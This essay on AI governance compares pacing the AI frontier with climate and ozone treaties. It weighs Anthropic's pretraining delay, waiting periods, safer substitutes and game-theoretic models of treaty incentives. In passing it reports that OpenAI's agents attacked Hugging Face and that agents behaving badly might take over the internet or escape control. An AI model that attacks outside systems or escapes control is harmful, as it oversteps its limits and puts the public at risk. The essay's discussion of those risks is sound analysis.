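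In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, begins with American law. He proposes risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and government power to block dangerous models. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

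It is unclear whether anyone could enforce such limits soon. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says the tools for slowing the whole field are missing and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already make American companies slow down with very little preparation. Both could be right, because the American government can inspect a company in California much more easily than one in Hangzhou.

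### What Anthropic's six weeks bought

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, before its developer refines its behaviour. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its *alignment*, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

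A six-week pause in pretraining sets a company back in a close race. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the pause would use up half its lead.

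The world gains much less time than Anthropic gives up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median resulting delay in dangerous capabilities of 2 to 3 days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. That is about one day for every two to three weeks that Anthropic waits. Anthropic's other research and everyone else's research continue during the wait.

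In the ten-country example of free riding, a country that acted alone also lost more than it gained. But a tonne of carbon dioxide that one country avoids emitting stays out of the air unless another country emits more. In AI, a rival can cancel most of the benefit of one company's restraint just by carrying on as before.

The estimate of two or three days is a fair measure of how much the delay slows AI, but it leaves out the delay's other possible benefits. If the delay makes the next Claude model harder to steal and less likely to deceive its users, people benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would. Amodei also believes in a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice attracts staff and customers and its rivals have to copy it.

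Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Lifland calculates that keeping this policy in place throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar results, but they also use the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not an independent check. They explain that researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, and that it is only slightly worse.

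Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures comes close to providing that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that the new offer amounts to slowing to 85.

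Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Without such pacing, a company that pauses has to guess whether its rivals will use the time to catch up.

### What a cheap substitute would be

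People have suggested at least three approaches that might replace dangerous kinds of AI, as isobutane replaced ozone-depleting coolants in refrigerators. One is to build narrow systems instead of general ones. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists but cannot break into a computer network.

Another proposal is to build systems that answer questions but do not act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design with no goals of its own. It would form theories about the world and answer questions with honest estimates of its uncertainty. They also suggested using it to check what AI agents are about to do.

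Developers could also keep today's general systems and add safety methods that have small drawbacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that block questions about making weapons. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24 per cent, and the share of ordinary traffic it refused by only 0.38 percentage points.

| Condition for closing a remedy gap | Narrow systems | Systems that do not act | Cheap safety methods |
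|---|---|---|---|
| It covers most of the harm | Only in some fields, and biological tools have dangers of their own | Much of loss of control, but people could still misuse the answers | Some misuse, but nobody has shown that they would control far more capable systems |
| It beats what people already use | Often, within its field | Not for customers who want work done for them | Almost, since the product stays the same |
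| It works in the countries holding back | Yes, but they would still want general systems | Untested | Yes, if developers there choose to use them |
| The losers can sell it | Yes | Yes, but agents may earn more | Yes |
| Adopting it means giving up the hazard | No | No | Only if users cannot remove them |

Giving up the hazard is the hardest condition to meet, as it was for solar power. A company can sell both AlphaFold and a general agent. A programmer could also turn a system like Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, then carrying out the answer. Customers seem to want agents, and Basu reports that OpenAI announced a range of more independent products on the same day as the White House accord. Safety filters come closest to a replacement, but anyone who can download a model can try to remove them.

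AI developers are in a better position than coal companies because they could sell the safer substitute themselves. A developer that was good at safety might, like DuPont, profit from rules that forced its rivals to match it. Anthropic already uses outside evaluators and wants the law to require them everywhere. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse the company of trying to capture its regulators. DuPont's commercial interest did not weaken the case against CFCs, and it made the treaty easier to reach.

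### Where the climate comparison fails

Climate negotiators have had decades, and their problem changed little from one meeting to the next. The Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate, but Amodei wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those in July might be able to take over the entire internet. A fast-moving problem may sometimes help people agree, though. The White House accord came about two months after the attacks, whereas governments took more than two years after the discovery of the ozone hole to agree on the Montreal Protocol.

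AI also has few producers, so in that respect it resembles CFCs more than coal. The chief executives who matter most in the United States have met around one table. But a model is a computer file, which makes it easier to copy than a chemical plant, and nobody can count the copies once a company publishes a model or someone steals one.

No government expected refrigerants to help it win a war. If a country cheated on the ozone treaty, the others lost some money and some ozone, but a country that secretly built much better AI might gain a military advantage that the others could not recover from. Governments would therefore want far better proof of compliance with an AI treaty. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic has pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under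 the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, though missiles are easier to count than AI training runs. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left, accusing Russia of cheating.

The private benefits are larger too. DuPont could manage without CFCs, but AI is Anthropic's entire business. Basu describes a leaked prospectus that sets out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Users also want AI's capabilities themselves, and the ability to find a flaw in a hospital's software can be used to repair the flaw or to exploit it.

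Finally, the harm from emissions depends on their total, so a climate treaty that covers nine tenths of them achieves most of the benefit. With AI, one careless developer might be enough to lose control of a dangerous system. Voluntary progress of the kind that spread solar panels would therefore protect people less well, because a developer who did not take part could still cause the harm.

### Two tests for which gap is larger

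We can compare the two gaps by asking whether binding rules would follow if only one of them closed. In an *acceptance test*, every government accepts the danger, but the remedy costs as much as it does now. In a *cheap-remedy test*, a cheap remedy appears, but governments are no more worried than they are today.

The hazard gap is larger if accepting the danger would bring rules but a cheap remedy would not. The remedy gap is larger if the reverse is true. If neither change would bring rules, each gap is wide enough to block agreement and the tests cannot rank them. Governments have largely accepted the danger of climate change but have not adopted binding cuts on the necessary scale. The Kigali Amendment, however, could attract even senators who doubted the danger, because cheap substitutes were available. The remedy gap is therefore larger for climate change.

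The acceptance test is harder to apply to AI, because governments might accept a small danger or an enormous one. Suppose that two countries each decide whether to build a very powerful AI, with payoffs invented for illustration. If neither builds it, both get 0. If both do, each gains 5. If only one does, it gains 20 and the other loses 20. Each country that builds also adds a chance *p* of a disaster in which both lose 100.

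If a country's rival holds back, the country gets 20 − 100*p* by building and 0 by holding back, so it holds back when *p* is above 20 per cent. If the rival builds, the country gets 5 − 200*p* by building and −20 − 100*p* by holding back, so it holds back only when *p* is above 25 per cent.

| Chance of disaster that each builder adds | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Both build, and both expect to gain |
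| 2.5% to 20% | Both build, though both would be better off if neither did |
| 20% to 25% | Each holds back if it trusts the other to do the same |
| Above 25% | Each holds back whatever the other does |

A government that put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent would be taking the danger very seriously, but it would still build AI. Governments that accept the danger will hold back on their own only when it looks so great that winning the race is not worth it. If they take the danger seriously but still think the race is worth winning, they need a treaty with inspections and penalties.

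Now suppose a safe design removes the danger but loses a country 1 in performance. A country gains by adopting it whenever 100*p* is more than 1, so a government that put the chance at 2 per cent would adopt it, but one that put it at zero would not. The smaller the loss in performance, the less likely a government has to think the danger is, but it still has to see some chance of it unless the design has other benefits that make up for the loss.

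### The case that the hazard gap is larger

1. Governments do not accept costly limits because of a danger they doubt.
2. The American government doubts that people could lose control of AI, and American companies lead the field.
3. Limits would be fairly easy to impose, because few companies build the most capable models.
4. Governments that feared a technology enough have accepted limits and inspections.
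5. If governments accepted the danger, binding rules would therefore follow.

Finke comes close to this view, pointing out that countries let international inspectors into their nuclear plants because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. The AI Futures Project supports the claim about ease. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try hard for an international deal.

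The White House accord offers some further support. Its controls are modest and six large companies had agreed to them, so making them law would have imposed little burden, but Trump doubted the danger and left them voluntary. His dislike of regulation and worry about losing the lead to China may also have influenced him.

The nuclear example is weaker than it looks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons, and its inspectors mostly visit the others. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands more warheads, although both already knew the weapons were dangerous. They agreed on some limits, but slowly, and both stayed heavily armed. If AI followed that course, the countries behind in the race might accept inspections while the leaders kept building.

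### The case that the remedy gap is larger

1. The people who run the leading AI companies already accept that the danger is serious.
2. They keep building, because they expect their rivals to overtake them if they stop.
3. Governments also have rivals, and no authority above them can enforce a bargain.
4. Governments that accepted the danger would therefore keep building too.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list coordination failures among the things that prevent action "even when everyone agrees on the problem". The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In its response to their statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepts that the world may at some point need to pace AI.

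Critics dispute whether the companies mean it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's talk of a global slowdown was genuine. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes that talk as part of a long effort to build a public story about safety. If the critics are right, we can't learn from the companies' behaviour what people do once they accept a danger. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against the critics, because the company gave something up, but a company that mainly wanted to look responsible might also accept a delay that short.

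A better objection is that governments can do things companies cannot. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between rival companies are legally difficult without government support. Congress could bind every American company at once, leaving them only foreign competitors to fear. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a government convinced of the danger could slow its companies down for a few months without a treaty.

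Whether a few months would be enough depends on the size of the danger, and people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about how large the danger is. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, but he also thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would require a deal with China. Part of their apparent dispute about the remedy is therefore a hazard gap.

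### The case that the answer depends on the danger

1. Some dangers of AI are much better established than others.
2. A remedy for one danger may do nothing about another.
3. Each danger therefore needs its own pair of tests, and the results may differ.

Nobody has made this argument in quite these terms, but both treaty studies offer some support for it. Scholefield and colleagues leave job losses out of their review because the proposed treaties would not address them. Finke warns that the signatories would have to agree on why they were limiting AI as well as on the limit, because a country worried about unemployment and one worried about rogue systems would want to lift the limit at different times.

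| Danger | Would acceptance bring binding rules? | Would a cheap remedy bring them? | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Probably not: governments largely accept it and have agreed on little more than alerts | Possibly, but better defences would spread without a treaty | Remedy |
| Biological misuse | Probably, since every country fears an epidemic | Probably, for models that companies keep on their own computers | Neither clearly |
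| Job loss | Not between countries, though perhaps within them | Perhaps within countries | Remedy |
| Loss of control | Only if governments thought it very likely | Probably not, while Washington doubts the danger | Depends on how much danger governments accept |

These answers are judgements, and the one on biological misuse may be too hopeful. Countries banned biological weapons in the 1970s, but the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. Binding rules on AI could be just as hard to check, especially for models that anyone can download. Governments that spy on each other's networks have reasons not to limit cyberattacks, even if they understand the danger well.

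One could also object that the dangers come from the same models. A general model that can find flaws in software may also be able to advise on a virus and do an accountant's job, and a limit on training would affect all three. Grey and Segerie stress that such risks overlap and make each other worse. Negotiators who chose a single limit would have to accept all its drawbacks at once, including the benefits everyone would give up. They could avoid this by starting with narrower rules, such as compulsory filters for questions about biological weapons, just as governments in Montreal agreed to halve CFCs but only to freeze halons.

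The two tests help least with the danger of losing control of AI. As long as the American president dismisses that danger, even a cheap remedy will probably remain voluntary, and a single developer who ignores the remedy could cause the harm. If the president came to believe there was a moderate risk, he would still have reason to fear that China would keep building, and Xi would have the same fear about the United States. Either of them would find it worthwhile to stop alone only if he believed the next system was very likely to escape control.
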